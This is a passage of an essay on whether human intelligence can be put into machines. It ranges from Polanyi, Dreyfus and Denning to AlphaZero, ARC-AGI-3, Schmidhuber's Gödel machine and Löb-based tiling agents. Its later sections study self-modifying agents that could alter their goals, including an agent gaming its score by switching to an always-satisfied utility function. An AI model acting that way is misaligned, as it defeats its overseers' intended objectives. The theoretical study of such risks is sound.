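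A defender of Penrose can answer that these systems learned from an enormous quantity of human mathematics, so perhaps people had the ideas and the program recombines them. Turing responded to this objection in 1948 by comparing it to crediting a teacher with a pupil's discoveries. The teacher may be pleased with his methods, but he would not claim the results unless he had communicated them to the pupil. Human mathematicians learn from their predecessors too. The objection is stronger for problems that resemble known ones, and it would weaken if programs kept solving open problems from different fields. The two Erdős solutions are a small sample for judging it.

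Test scores don't show whether such a program understands its proofs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* explains that Penrose infers from the Gödelian argument that consciousness must arise from quantum processes, and that explaining it may take a revolution in physics. He could still be right about consciousness, but his argument relies on mathematical insight, and each theorem that a program proves on ordinary hardware makes it harder to hold that proving theorems requires consciousness or new physics. Denning wrote in 1990 that in fifty years many machines would perform tasks that people then associated with thinking, and that people would still regard them as only machines. Even if people are right to regard them that way, such a machine could still satisfy Good's definition, which concerns what a machine can do and doesn't require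 it to be conscious.

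## Whether human skill can be put into a program, since 1958

Everyday skill may be a better place than mathematics to look for an ability that programs lack, because programs can check proofs. Few people can explain how they recognise a friend across the street or how they know that a remark was a joke, and it is hard to see how a programmer could write instructions for something that nobody can explain. This argument, which doesn't need a theorem, began as a point about human knowledge, became a forecast about AI research in the 1960s, and is now Peter Denning's main reason for thinking that machines will not match human intelligence.

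### Polanyi's cyclist

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi developed the idea of tacit knowledge in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and summarised it in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) as "we can know more than we can tell". Cycling was one of his favourite examples. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side turns the handlebars towards that side, and the resulting curve brings the bicycle upright. Polanyi gave the rule in 1958 that, for a given lean, the curvature must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. A bicycle leaning at an angle θ and moving at speed v stays balanced on a curve of radius r if tan θ = v²/(gr), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 19 metres at 4 metres per second and about 75 metres at 8 metres per second. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and a learner who memorised it would still fall off.

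Polanyi thought that skilled people follow rules. *A Toolkit for Travelling Facts*, a paper from the London School of Economics, quotes his description of skill as "the observance of a set of rules which are not known as such" to the performer. In a passage reprinted in Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*, he says that an apprentice who watches and copies a master picks up the rules of the craft, including some that the master doesn't know he follows.

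Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, explains why such knowledge is hard to put into words. We can attend to a thing or rely on it while attending to something else, but we cannot do both at once. A batsman who looks at his bat instead of the ball misses the stroke. Similarly, we rely on the details of a face to see whose it is. The British police of the time had a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but even then the picture was only one clue among others. Polanyi also cites experiments in which psychologists showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects came to expect the shock when they saw those syllables, but named the wrong ones when asked which they were.

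He thought such details could be discovered. People in experiments of this kind could easily observe them once someone had identified them, and he allowed that we might find out how we balance on a bicycle or stay afloat in water. His point was that we can cycle and swim without this knowledge. But he insisted that instructions always leave a gap, which learners have to bridge by their own intelligent effort, and his account doesn't explain how a machine could make that effort.

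### Dreyfus and the first programs

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used this kind of observation to argue against AI. RAND, a non-profit research corporation, had asked him to assess its AI programme under Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field. According to Brey (2001), Dreyfus concluded that Newell and Simon had shown that computers could solve specific types of problem, but had given no evidence of insight into intelligence itself.

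In 1957 Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, compared these forecasts with the record. In October 1960 the chess program that Newell and Simon wrote with J. C. Shaw lost its last official game to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, which Dreyfus considered the clearest failure. In every area he examined, he found quick success on simple cases, followed by confident announcements and then a standstill.

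Dreyfus attributed the standstill to three things that people do and programs don't. People take account of facts at the edge of their attention, distinguish what is essential in a problem from what is accidental, and leave a meaning vague until the task requires precision. His best example is a bet on a horse race. A bettor usually considers the horse's age, its jockey and its past results, but once in a while something else decides the race, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or the jockey's quarrel with the owner. A program that checked every such fact would never finish, and one that ignored them would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. The programmer could not list the relevant facts beforehand, because the list has no end. A second program could pick out the essential facts, but it would need some way of telling which facts are essential, so the same problem would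 recur at every level.

From this he predicted that programs would do well at rote tasks and at simple formal ones, such as noughts and crosses or elementary logic. They would make only a little progress in chess and go, which have exact rules but too many possibilities to search. He expected digital computers to make no progress in everyday activities such as understanding language or guessing riddles.

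Dreyfus accepted that the brain obeys physics and chemistry and that a digital computer could therefore simulate it in principle, a concession that defenders of AI sometimes overlook. So he did not claim that thought is uncomputable in Turing's sense. But he thought the possibility of simulation did not help researchers, since nobody knew the equations and solving them would take far too long. His argument concerns programs that receive their information as a list of separate facts, each of which somebody has defined in advance. Nearly all the programs he examined in 1965 were of this kind.

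Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, drafted a fierce reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, which has a chapter headed "Liars?" on whether Simon had hidden his difficulties. Dreyfus was right about the timetable, at least, because no computer was close to winning the chess title in 1967. He was less accurate about the boundary itself, which he had suggested might already be near. He had also suggested that programs would always lose some games that people can win, although he admitted that in chess this was only a practical objection. In 1997 an IBM computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mostly through the fast search that Dreyfus had thought inadequate.

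### Five stages of skill

In 1972 Dreyfus extended his argument in the book *What Computers Can't Do*, where he gave a central role to the human body, which he had mentioned in 1965 only in a footnote. What he still lacked was a detailed account of how people become experts. He and his brother Stuart, an operations researcher at Berkeley, supplied one in a report for the US Air Force. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1980), in *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*, describe a pilot's progress roughly as follows:

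1. A novice reads the instruments and applies rules to the readings.
2. A competent pilot recognises patterns that no single reading defines, such as being about to stall, and knows guidelines for correcting them.
3. A proficient pilot sees the whole situation in the light of a goal. When he is landing, his angle to the runway stands out, and he ignores the ground beyond the far end.
4. An expert has met so many situations that each one prompts the right action at once. Pilots at this stage report that they no longer feel they are operating an aeroplane; they are simply flying.
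5. A master sometimes stops monitoring himself altogether, and performs better still.

*Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition* (Rousse and Dreyfus, 2021) keeps the main idea that in normal conditions experts don't solve problems or make decisions but "do what normally works". If that is right, a programmer who interviews an expert will collect rules the expert doesn't use, either ones he learned as a novice or ones he invents that seem to fit.

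The evidence for the model comes mostly from performers' own descriptions of learning to fly, play chess or improvise jazz. The brothers also cite an experiment in which 24 people had to work out which of four cards to turn over to test an "if ... then" rule. With arbitrary symbols on the cards, 7 people got it right, compared with 22 when the same puzzle was about sealed envelopes and the stamps they needed. Familiar material clearly helps, but this doesn't show how people reason about it, since a person could have rules for envelopes and none for abstract cards. The brothers acknowledged that there is "no in-principle argument" to show that the brain doesn't store experience as abstract rules, but said they saw no experimental evidence that it does.

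### Expert systems and Cyc

Meanwhile, programmers were testing the idea in practice, on a large scale, with expert systems, which are programs that apply logical rules collected from specialists. Peter Denning and the computer scientist Ted Lewis review the results in *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (2019), an article in American Scientist. One success was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed in 1980 for the Digital Equipment Corporation. It recommended configurations of the company's VAX computers to meet customers' requirements, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated 25 million dollars a year. But builders soon found that specialists often could not say what they knew, and early medical systems made mistakes that no doctor would make. It probably helped XCON that engineers had designed every part it dealt with, so somebody already knew the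 rules.

Many researchers concluded that expert systems lacked common sense, and in 1984 Douglas Lenat set out to write it down. His project, Cyc, collected everyday facts and rules in a database that other programs could consult. After 40 years it had 25 million entries, according to *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, a Taylor & Francis press release about Denning's latest book. Denning and Lewis conclude that Cyc never got an expert system to behave like a human. Denning takes this failure as proof that much of what makes people experts cannot be expressed as statements.

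Bad design probably doesn't explain Cyc's failure, because the project had four decades to correct its design and earlier expert systems had a similar history. Together, Cyc and those systems are good evidence that people cannot write down all they know. Cyc has little bearing on whether a machine could acquire the same knowledge in another way, because people wrote its entries by hand.

### Seven levels of learning machine

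Denning and Lewis rank machines by the functions they can learn. In their ranking, a machine at a lower level cannot learn some of the functions that a machine at a higher level can.

| Level | Kind of machine | Where its abilities come from | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automation | Designers fix them, and the machine learns nothing new | Thermostat, autopilot |
| 1 | Rule-based systems | Programmers write logical rules | Deep Blue, XCON |
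| 2 | Supervised learning | A trainer supplies inputs with the correct outputs | Networks that recognise faces |
| 3 | Unsupervised learning | The machine improves itself without a trainer | AutoClass, AlphaGo, AlphaZero |
| 4 | Multiagent interactions | They emerge from many agents, some of them possibly human | The speech recogniser HEARSAY, teams of chess players and programs |
| 5 | Creative AI | The machine would be creative without a team | None |
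| 6 | Aspirational AI | The machine would reason, understand and be conscious | None |

They say that no working machine existed at level 5 or 6, and doubt that one will exist. They think creativity is a social process in which many people judge new possibilities. They also think that much of what a person seems to know is spread across the people he deals with, and that he recalls it by talking to them. On this view, software on its own won't produce general intelligence, and AI may work best in teams with people. They infer that "human intelligence is not computable", and expect the conclusion to be unpopular.

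The word "computable" has an exact meaning, and the article doesn't establish that intelligence falls outside it. Turing's proof about halting covers every possible program, whereas Denning and Lewis list the machines of 2019 and leave two rows empty. An empty row could mean that nobody can build such a machine or that nobody has built one yet. The lower rows don't rank computability either, since the programs at levels 1 to 4 run on the same ordinary computers. Denning and Lewis also say that their ranking avoids any definition of intelligence, yet they conclude from it that no machine so far has any intelligence.

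A reader, A. Louise Perkins, found another weakness. In a letter printed with a reply in Perkins, Denning and Lewis (2020), *Hierarchy of Learning*, she objected that levels 5 and 6 name goals, whereas the lower levels name methods. If a machine without a trainer learned enough to be creative, she asked, how would it differ from a level 3 machine? The article itself includes an awkward example, AutoClass, a NASA program that in 1988 sorted 5,425 observations from an infrared telescope into classes. It agreed with the astronomers except at one point, where they credited it with a discovery. In their reply, Denning and Lewis conceded that the top two levels "are a little different", because no such machine exists and "no one knows whether they can be built". That position is reasonable, but someone who holds it cannot also claim that human intelligence is not computable.

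### *Turing's Mistake*

Denning (2026), in *Turing's Mistake*, goes further into what machines are supposed to lack. He traces the trouble to two ideas in Turing's 1950 paper: that intelligence can exist without a body, and so in software, and that a game of imitation can confirm it. Against them he sets five kinds of tacit knowledge that, as the press release reports, he thinks machine learning cannot capture:

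- common sense;
- our daily dealings with other people and our surroundings;
- feelings and perceptions;
- performance skills, such as playing the violin;
- social and historical culture.

Denning argues that the "representation problem" keeps these skills out of machines. A computer can work only on data and instructions that someone has encoded in a physical form. We can often encode a description of a skilful result, but we don't know how to encode the skill itself because we don't know what to measure in the body that has it. A virtuoso cannot tell a pupil how to produce a beautiful sound, and Denning says a robot that copied her movements would still have no idea how she or her audience felt. He makes a similar argument about words. Their meaning depends on context, which depends on earlier conversations, which had contexts of their own, and so on without end. This resembles Dreyfus's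 argument that the list of relevant facts is endless. Language models, Denning says, process words without ever reaching their meanings.

Denning expects networks of AI agents to develop an intelligence of their own that stays below the human level but still causes severe problems. He considers this a greater threat than a take-over by superintelligent machines, and the publisher's description of *Turing's Mistake* warns of "not-very-intelligent machines" that force people to conform to their goals. One can accept this warning without accepting his view of tacit knowledge. But the warning makes machines' lack of tacit knowledge a less important limit. If they can already do so much damage without it, then a good deal of power doesn't depend on it.

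Denning also allows that neural networks acquire tacit knowledge that people cannot read. He seems not to notice how much this concedes. Training produced that knowledge without engineers working out how to encode it, so our inability to encode a piece of knowledge doesn't prove that a machine cannot have it. Denning must then argue that machine knowledge is of the wrong sort. In *Has AI been chasing the wrong dream since Alan Turing?*, a review of the book, Sandle (2026) says the book's question is which parts of human intelligence we should not mistake for computation. That question is about people, and a machine might equal us at a task whatever the answer is.

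### Rules that nobody can state

The argument from tacit knowledge treats three claims about a skill as one: that nobody can state its rules, that no rules describe it, and that no program can acquire it from examples or practice. Polanyi's example of the cyclist shows that these claims are separate. Cyclists cannot state the rule by which they balance, but Polanyi wrote down a rule that describes, at least roughly, what they do. A program can also acquire the skill, as the Danish researchers Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm showed in simulation in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998). In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and adjusts itself so that those with better results become more likely. Their program could turn the handlebars and shift the rider's weight, and while it learned to balance, its only guidance was a penalty each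 time the bicycle fell over. It learned to stay up, and later to ride towards a target, without being given Polanyi's rule.

A trained network is still a program, so if training succeeds, some rule produces the skilled behaviour, even though nobody can put it into words. Denning and Lewis rightly complain that trained networks are inscrutable in this way.

If no rules described human skill, training would have nothing to approximate, which would be a serious obstacle to putting that skill into a program. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith have defended a claim of this kind with arguments about mathematical models. Interviews with experts don't support it, because experts would be equally unable to explain their skill whether their brains followed a very complicated rule or none at all.

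Even where a rule exists, a program may fail to learn it because it never receives the necessary information. Even a million recordings of violin music contain no direct measurement of how hard the player pressed the strings. Denning's representation problem is most usefully read as a problem of missing information, since text and sound carry only part of what a musician's hands receive. More sensors help, and so does practice, because a machine that practises generates its own data.

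A master cannot teach an apprentice his skill by describing it, any more than he can put it into a computer that way. Apprentices still learn the skill, through example and practice. So if tacit knowledge separates people from machines, the difference must lie in what each can learn.

### Learning from masters and learning alone

Go was a good test, since Dreyfus had listed it with chess among the games that call for "global intuition". In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean grandmaster Lee Sedol. Denning and Lewis write, mistakenly, that it began with only the rules and no examples of games. David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind explain in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016) that they first trained a network to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions from an online server.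 The program then improved by playing against itself. Denning and Lewis's description fits its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which started from the rules in 2017 and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

AlphaGo resembled Polanyi's apprentice, who picks up from masters what they cannot explain, but AlphaGo Zero learned without human examples. DeepMind then generalised the method as AlphaZero, which trained for 9 hours on chess, 12 hours on the Japanese game shogi and 13 days on go. These times understate how much it practised, because the 9 hours of chess included about 44 million games, far more than any person could play.

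AlphaZero combines a search through possible moves with a network that estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. In chess it examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish, the conventional program it beat, examined about 60 million. Dreyfus had described how a chess master zeroes in on a promising part of the board before counting out the moves, and had seen no way to program that first step. AlphaZero's network performs it without anyone having written the rules, though it may not do so the way a master does.

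Denning and Lewis accept AlphaZero as a breakthrough but point out that it needs exact rules and a clear reward. They doubt that the method works in social life, where one has to infer the game by watching others play.

### Games without instructions, and conversation

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests part of this doubt. Its small game-like environments come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out what the actions do and what counts as winning, and win without wasting too many moves. People can solve all the environments. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a best AI score of about 0.5 per cent around the benchmark's release in March. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

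These figures come from the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes observations to a model and its actions back. On a different harness, with OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view, Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the same day. The lower figure is the fair one to compare with other models. Developers also had six months to prepare for this type of puzzle, so part of the gain may come from practice with the format. Still, Dreyfus thought that computers could not work out for themselves which facts matter in a problem, and these puzzles require them to do that. But the environments remain small and exact, unlike everyday situations such as a family quarrel.

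Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran Turing's own test of conversation in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), with students and online volunteers as judges. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a particular sort of young person, judges picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. Without that instruction, the figure was 36 per cent. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, got 23 per cent.

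Denning predicts that language models will never achieve the aim of Turing's test, which he takes to be machine thought indistinguishable from human thought. GPT-4.5 did more than enough to pass on the terms Turing set in 1950, which were five minutes and an average judge. But five minutes is short, and the result depended heavily on the instruction the model was given. The judges also took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, which means they could tell the two apart to some extent but drew the wrong conclusion. A test with expert judges and a whole day would be harder, and Denning's prediction may hold up better there.

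### Manual skill

Denning's case looks stronger for physical skills. Papert opened his reply to Dreyfus with a section called "The Metaphysics of Ping-Pong". In 2024, *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis*, by David D'Ambrosio and colleagues at DeepMind, described a robot that faced 29 people it had not played before. It won 13 of the matches, beating all the beginners and 55 per cent of the intermediate players but losing to every advanced player.

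Household work is less spectacular but more varied. *A VLA That Learns From Experience*, published by the American robotics company Physical Intelligence in November 2025, describes a robot that folded laundry, assembled boxes and made espresso on a professional machine. A VLA, or vision–language–action model, turns camera images and a verbal instruction into movements. The robot learned first from human demonstrations, then from people correcting its mistakes while it worked and from which of its own attempts had succeeded. On some of the hardest tasks, this second stage more than doubled the amount of work it finished in a given time and roughly halved its failures.

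The company ran these trials itself, and they covered only three kinds of chore, whereas Denning says there are "thousands of domains" in which we cannot communicate our skills to machines. But the trials do show a machine acquiring manual know-how that nobody encoded, and improving through practice. They don't show how far this extends, or how much practice a robot would need for a skill as fine as a surgeon's. A robot cannot practice as fast as a program that plays 44 million games in nine hours, because laundry takes time to fold and cups break.

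### Imitation and understanding

Critics can answer that all of this is imitation, since a program that passes for a person in conversation need not know what it is talking about, and a robot violinist would feel nothing. Denning and Lewis themselves observe that once we have built a machine that does something intelligent, we stop calling it intelligent. This habit makes the critics' answer too easy, because if critics dismiss every success as imitation on the grounds that a machine achieved it, no result could count against them.

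Some versions of the reply can be tested. Denning and Lewis report that a few pieces of tape in the right places can make a network read a stop sign as a speed limit, a mistake that a person who understands road signs wouldn't make. If understanding means coping with cases unlike those one has learned from, a program without it will fail on such cases, and anyone can look for the failures. Denning's remarks about context can be tested too. He says that context tells us whether someone is sarcastic or sincere, and whether to use tact or humour. Researchers could record conversations between strangers, ask the speakers what they meant, and compare programs' guesses with other people's.

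Denning's violinist would make a good test too. Orchestras already hold auditions behind a screen, and a jury could listen that way to a robot and several professionals playing pieces the robot had not practised. If juries still picked out the robot as the worse musician after its builders had worked on it for years, that would be evidence that training had missed part of the skill. If they couldn't, Denning could still maintain that the robot doesn't know how the music feels, because an audition can't test that.

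## Machines that change themselves only after a proof, since 2003

AlphaZero became far better at chess through practice, but its training procedure stayed as DeepMind had written it. Good's argument depends on a machine that can also redesign the part of itself that does the improving. This is risky because a machine that damages its own judgement may no longer be able to notice the damage. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, described what he called the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worth making.

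Earlier self-modifying programs from Schmidhuber's group worked by trial, making a change and later undoing it if rewards had not started to arrive faster. Schmidhuber (2003) points out in *Gödel Machines* that this method doesn't necessarily favour the best changes. It can also be hopelessly slow. If the task is to do well over a whole lifetime, fully testing one way of behaving takes that whole lifetime, leaving no time to try another. A proof can establish in advance how such a test would turn out.

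### How the Gödel machine works

The machine starts with a program that has two parts. One is an ordinary problem solver, which deals with the outside world and can be crude. The other searches for proofs.

A utility function defines what the machine is supposed to achieve. In Schmidhuber's standard version, the utility at time t is the total reward that the machine can expect from then until the end of its life at time T:

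u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + ... + r(T)]

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, and E is the expected value, given what the machine knows about its surroundings. Computing takes time and may have other drawbacks, so a long search for proofs can lower the utility.

The machine also contains axioms about everything that affects this sum. They describe:

- how each instruction changes the contents of the memory;
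- which events bring rewards and what each action costs;
- how the surroundings may respond to what the machine does;
- the contents of the memory at the start, including the program itself;
- the utility function;
- ordinary arithmetic and probability.

A program can contain a complete description of itself, even though this may seem circular. Programmers have long known how to write programs that print their own text.

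The proof searcher tries out what Schmidhuber calls proof techniques, which are programs that write proofs. They can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording what is in the memory, so they cannot add an invalid step. Each technique w has a weight P(w), which is larger for shorter programs. In round i, the searcher runs every technique whose weight is at least 1/2ⁱ, for 2ⁱ × P(w) steps. A technique with weight 1/8 therefore gets one step in round 3, two in round 4 and four in round 5. The searcher eventually runs every technique, but it spends most of its time on the short ones.

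A technique also proposes a piece of code that would rewrite the machine. It then has to prove what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

u(run the rewrite at time t) > u(leave the program as it is at time t)

If the searcher finds such a proof early enough, the machine runs the rewrite. The rewrite may replace any of the software, including the problem solver, the proof searcher and the axioms. It may even replace the utility function, but only if the change is an improvement under the old one.

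This last condition matters more generally. Everitt and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, conclude that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifications and judges the future by its current utility function. An agent that judged the future by the utility function it would have then could get a perfect score by switching to one that is always satisfied.

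### What the optimality theorem promises

Schmidhuber proves that any rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal". The right-hand side of the target theorem is the utility of leaving the program unchanged. This includes the possibility of finding a better rewrite later, because the unchanged program would go on searching. So if the machine proves that rewriting now has the higher utility, it has also proved that this is better than waiting for anything its searcher would find later.

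The result is weaker than the phrase "globally optimal" suggests. The theorem compares rewriting now with carrying on, and does not rank the new program against all possible programs. It also assumes only that the axioms are consistent, and consistent axioms can be false. For example, a robot with a false axiom about where a bridge is could prove that it will get home sooner by a route that actually leads off a cliff.

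The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will find any rewrite. The searcher is efficient in that it takes at most a constant multiple of the time the best technique would need, but that constant is about 1/P(w). If each extra bit in a technique halves its weight, the constant for a technique 100 bits long is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Schmidhuber hopes the machine will find a faster way to search, but it has to use the slow searcher to find the proof for that change.

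Schmidhuber acknowledges a deeper limitation. By Gödel's theorem, some true statements have no proof from the machine's axioms, possibly including some that a rewrite would help. Even with unlimited computing power, the machine must ignore every improvement that it cannot prove to be one. A real machine must also ignore improvements whose proofs need more time or memory than it has. Schmidhuber isn't worried, because he thinks humans could not do much with an unprovable improvement either. This seems wrong, because programmers regularly adopt changes that nobody has proved to be improvements, as did his own earlier programs. Requiring a proof therefore excludes many good changes that people would make, along with bad ones.

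His answer to Rice's theorem is better. He concedes that, on a strict reading, perhaps only trivial improvements are provable. But the theorem concerns what programs do on infinitely many inputs, whereas a machine with a finite life will meet only a finite number of events. Usually nobody knows beforehand whether a given program has a provable improvement, so people have to search for one, and the machine can do the same.

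The axioms about the machine's surroundings pose a more practical difficulty. Hardware is easy to describe exactly because engineers designed it to follow exact rules. But to prove that a new version will translate letters better, the machine would need axioms about the letters people will write. No one knows how to supply these except as a rough statistical model, and any proof would be only as good as that model. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 keeps Schmidhuber's name for the idea but uses tests instead of proofs.

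### Löb's theorem

Schmidhuber gives the example of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher. This change should be easy to justify, because it will surely save more time than it takes to make. But a faster searcher increases the reward only if the rewrites it finds are good. The machine can prove that it will make only rewrites that can be proved good from its axioms. To conclude that they really will be good, it must assume that whatever can be proved from its axioms is true. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a formal system can prove little of this assumption about itself.

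Let F be a formal system that includes elementary arithmetic, and let S be any statement. Löb's theorem states that if F proves "if F proves S, then S is true", then F proves S. So if F cannot prove Goldbach's conjecture, F also cannot prove "if F proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true".

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

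1. Suppose that F proves "if F proves S, then S is true".
2. Add the axiom "S is false" to F. The enlarged system can then prove that F does not prove S.
3. If the new axiom contradicted the old ones, F would prove S. So the enlarged system has in effect proved that it is itself consistent.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, the enlarged system must therefore be inconsistent.
5. So "S is false" does contradict the axioms of F, which means that F proves S.

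Penrose's mathematician, who was certain that her own reasoning was sound, ran into similar trouble.

### Successors that trust weaker and weaker systems

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, and Marcello Herreshoff work out what this means for a machine that builds other machines. They call the difficulty the Löbian obstacle. Suppose a machine takes an action only if it can prove in F that the action is safe, and it has designed a successor that follows the same rule but thinks faster. The machine can prove that the successor will take only actions that F proves safe. To conclude that the successor will be safe, it must also prove in F, for each possible action, that if F proves the action safe, then the action is safe. By Löb's theorem, F proves this only for actions it already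 proves safe.

The machine could still prove the successor's possible actions safe one at a time. But if it could do all the successor's thinking in advance, it would have little need for a successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff hold that a good account of trust must cover a successor whose decisions its builder cannot predict. The obstacle arises even for an exact copy, so it doesn't depend on the successor being strange or badly made.

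A machine can get round this by reasoning in a stronger system than its successor does. Let F₀ be ordinary arithmetic. Let F₁ be F₀ with extra axioms stating that whatever F₀ proves is true, let F₂ do the same for F₁, and let F₃ do the same for F₂. Then the succession goes like this:

1. The first machine reasons in F₃, which vouches for F₂. So it can approve a successor that acts on proofs in F₂.
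2. This successor can approve another that acts on proofs in F₁.
3. The third machine can approve a fourth that acts on proofs in F₀.
4. The fourth machine has no axioms that vouch for F₀, and so no general reason to approve a successor, even a copy of itself.

The fourth machine can still make changes whose results it can work out case by case. The designers could also have started with F₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, which would allow a million generations of successors and may be more than anyone needs. But they would have to choose the number in advance, and each generation would accept fewer mathematical truths than the one before. Adding infinite levels doesn't remove the problem, because a machine that trusted every numbered system would still have to give its successor one of them, and the countdown would start from there.

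The lost truths would hardly matter in engineering, since they are mostly statements about the reliability of formal systems. The loss of trust is more serious for a design that forbids any change without a proof. A version of Löb's theorem also applies to reasoners with limited memory and time, so being finite isn't enough for a real machine to avoid the problem.

### The case for demanding proof

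Testing successors instead of proving things about them would avoid the difficulty, but Yudkowsky, in his announcement of the paper, argued against this for changes that could cause a catastrophe, such as changes to the code that represents the machine's goals. He worried that tests leave a separate risk at each step. If each change has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of ruining the machine's goals, the machine has about a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 changes safely, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through 10,000. The risk doesn't grow this way with proofs from the same axioms, because if the axioms are true, every statement the machine proves from them is true.

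Yudkowsky limited this argument to the early stages of self-improvement and to what happens on a computer chip, where exact axioms are realistic. He also said the paper was very far from describing how a real AI would work. He compared it to explaining how a machine with infinite computing power could play perfect chess. Such an explanation is not enough to build a good chess program, he said, but someone who cannot give it is confused about chess.

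In the discussion under the announcement, one reader replied that AI might take any of a huge number of forms, so work on a single model was unlikely to be relevant. He saw no reason to prefer the paper's model to other self-improving systems, such as the Chinese economy or a chess program that adjusts its own weightings. So far he looks right about the form, since the leading systems of 2026 are trained neural networks that act without needing a proof first. But Yudkowsky's calculation applies to any long series of changes with independent risks, whoever or whatever makes them.

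### Stability without proof

The 2013 paper offers partial solutions for machines that reason by strict logic. One approach uses an endless sequence of formal systems, each of which proves that the next is reliable, provided that a certain number is not the code of a contradiction in set theory. The first machine checks the number 1, the second checks 2, and so on, and each can then approve its successor. But none of the machines can prove that all the numbers will pass, so none can establish that the whole succession is sound.

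Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had only "a very crude extension" of their results to machines that work with probabilities. New evidence can make a probable belief improbable, whereas a logical proof stays valid whatever else one learns. But probabilities also offer a way around Löb's theorem, since a machine can assign a high probability to its axioms being reliable without having proved that they are.

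Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI developed this idea in 2016 as logical induction. They describe a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements as if they were prices in a betting market. A ticket on a statement pays 1 dollar if the statement is true, so a price of 80 cents means an 80 per cent probability. The program sets its prices each day so that no bettor with a reasonably fast strategy can win an unlimited amount while risking only a limited amount. If the prices kept deviating from a pattern that a fast program could find, some bettor could exploit this, so the prices come to reflect such patterns, often long before anyone has a proof.

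One of these patterns is that consistent axioms never produce a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the probability the program assigns on day n to their yielding no contradiction within n steps approaches 1 as n grows, but its probability that they will never yield one always stays below 1. The program also learns to defer to its own later probabilities, and so gains a kind of trust in its future self.

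The method gives up speed as well as certainty. Its guarantees concern the long run and set no useful deadline, and the program is far too slow for practical problems. The guarantees also allow any number of early mistakes, as long as the bettors' winnings stay limited. This makes them poorly suited to a machine deciding whether to rewrite its goals, because after one mistake it might make all its later decisions with the new goals.

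Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, study agents that choose whatever has the highest expected utility. They say a property "tiles" if an agent with that property has no motive to change it. Their first result is about an agent that starts by choosing a complete plan for how to respond to everything it might observe. If the agent's success depends only on how it behaves and not on how it thinks, then for any plan that involves self-modification, a plan without it leads to the same behaviour. The two plans do equally well, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

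Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because no powerful agent could choose all its responses in one huge computation. But an agent that chooses them one at a time may fail to coordinate with itself. For example, it might have to press a red or a green button, lose its memory of the choice and then press again. It gets 10 dollars for green twice, 5 dollars for red twice and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other self to press red, it should press red too, and it ends up with 5 dollars instead of 10. Such an agent has a reason to change how it makes decisions. The second result assumes that no such situation arises, so the agent's trust in itself rests on what they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good. They then look for more modest assumptions, and present all their results as sketches.

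These results give conditions under which an agent has no reason to abandon its way of making decisions, which would be valuable if that way were safe. Good's argument also depends on an agent being able to recognise a better way, and the results don't explain how it could.

### Successors with new axioms

Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, object that a Gödel machine can never go beyond what its original axioms imply, because any axioms it adds must follow from the old ones. To remove this limit, they give up the demand for proof and suggest that whenever a system meets a question it cannot decide, it should build a successor with a richer framework. The successor must be able to represent the reasoning that its predecessor had validated, and it must settle at least one question that its predecessor could not.

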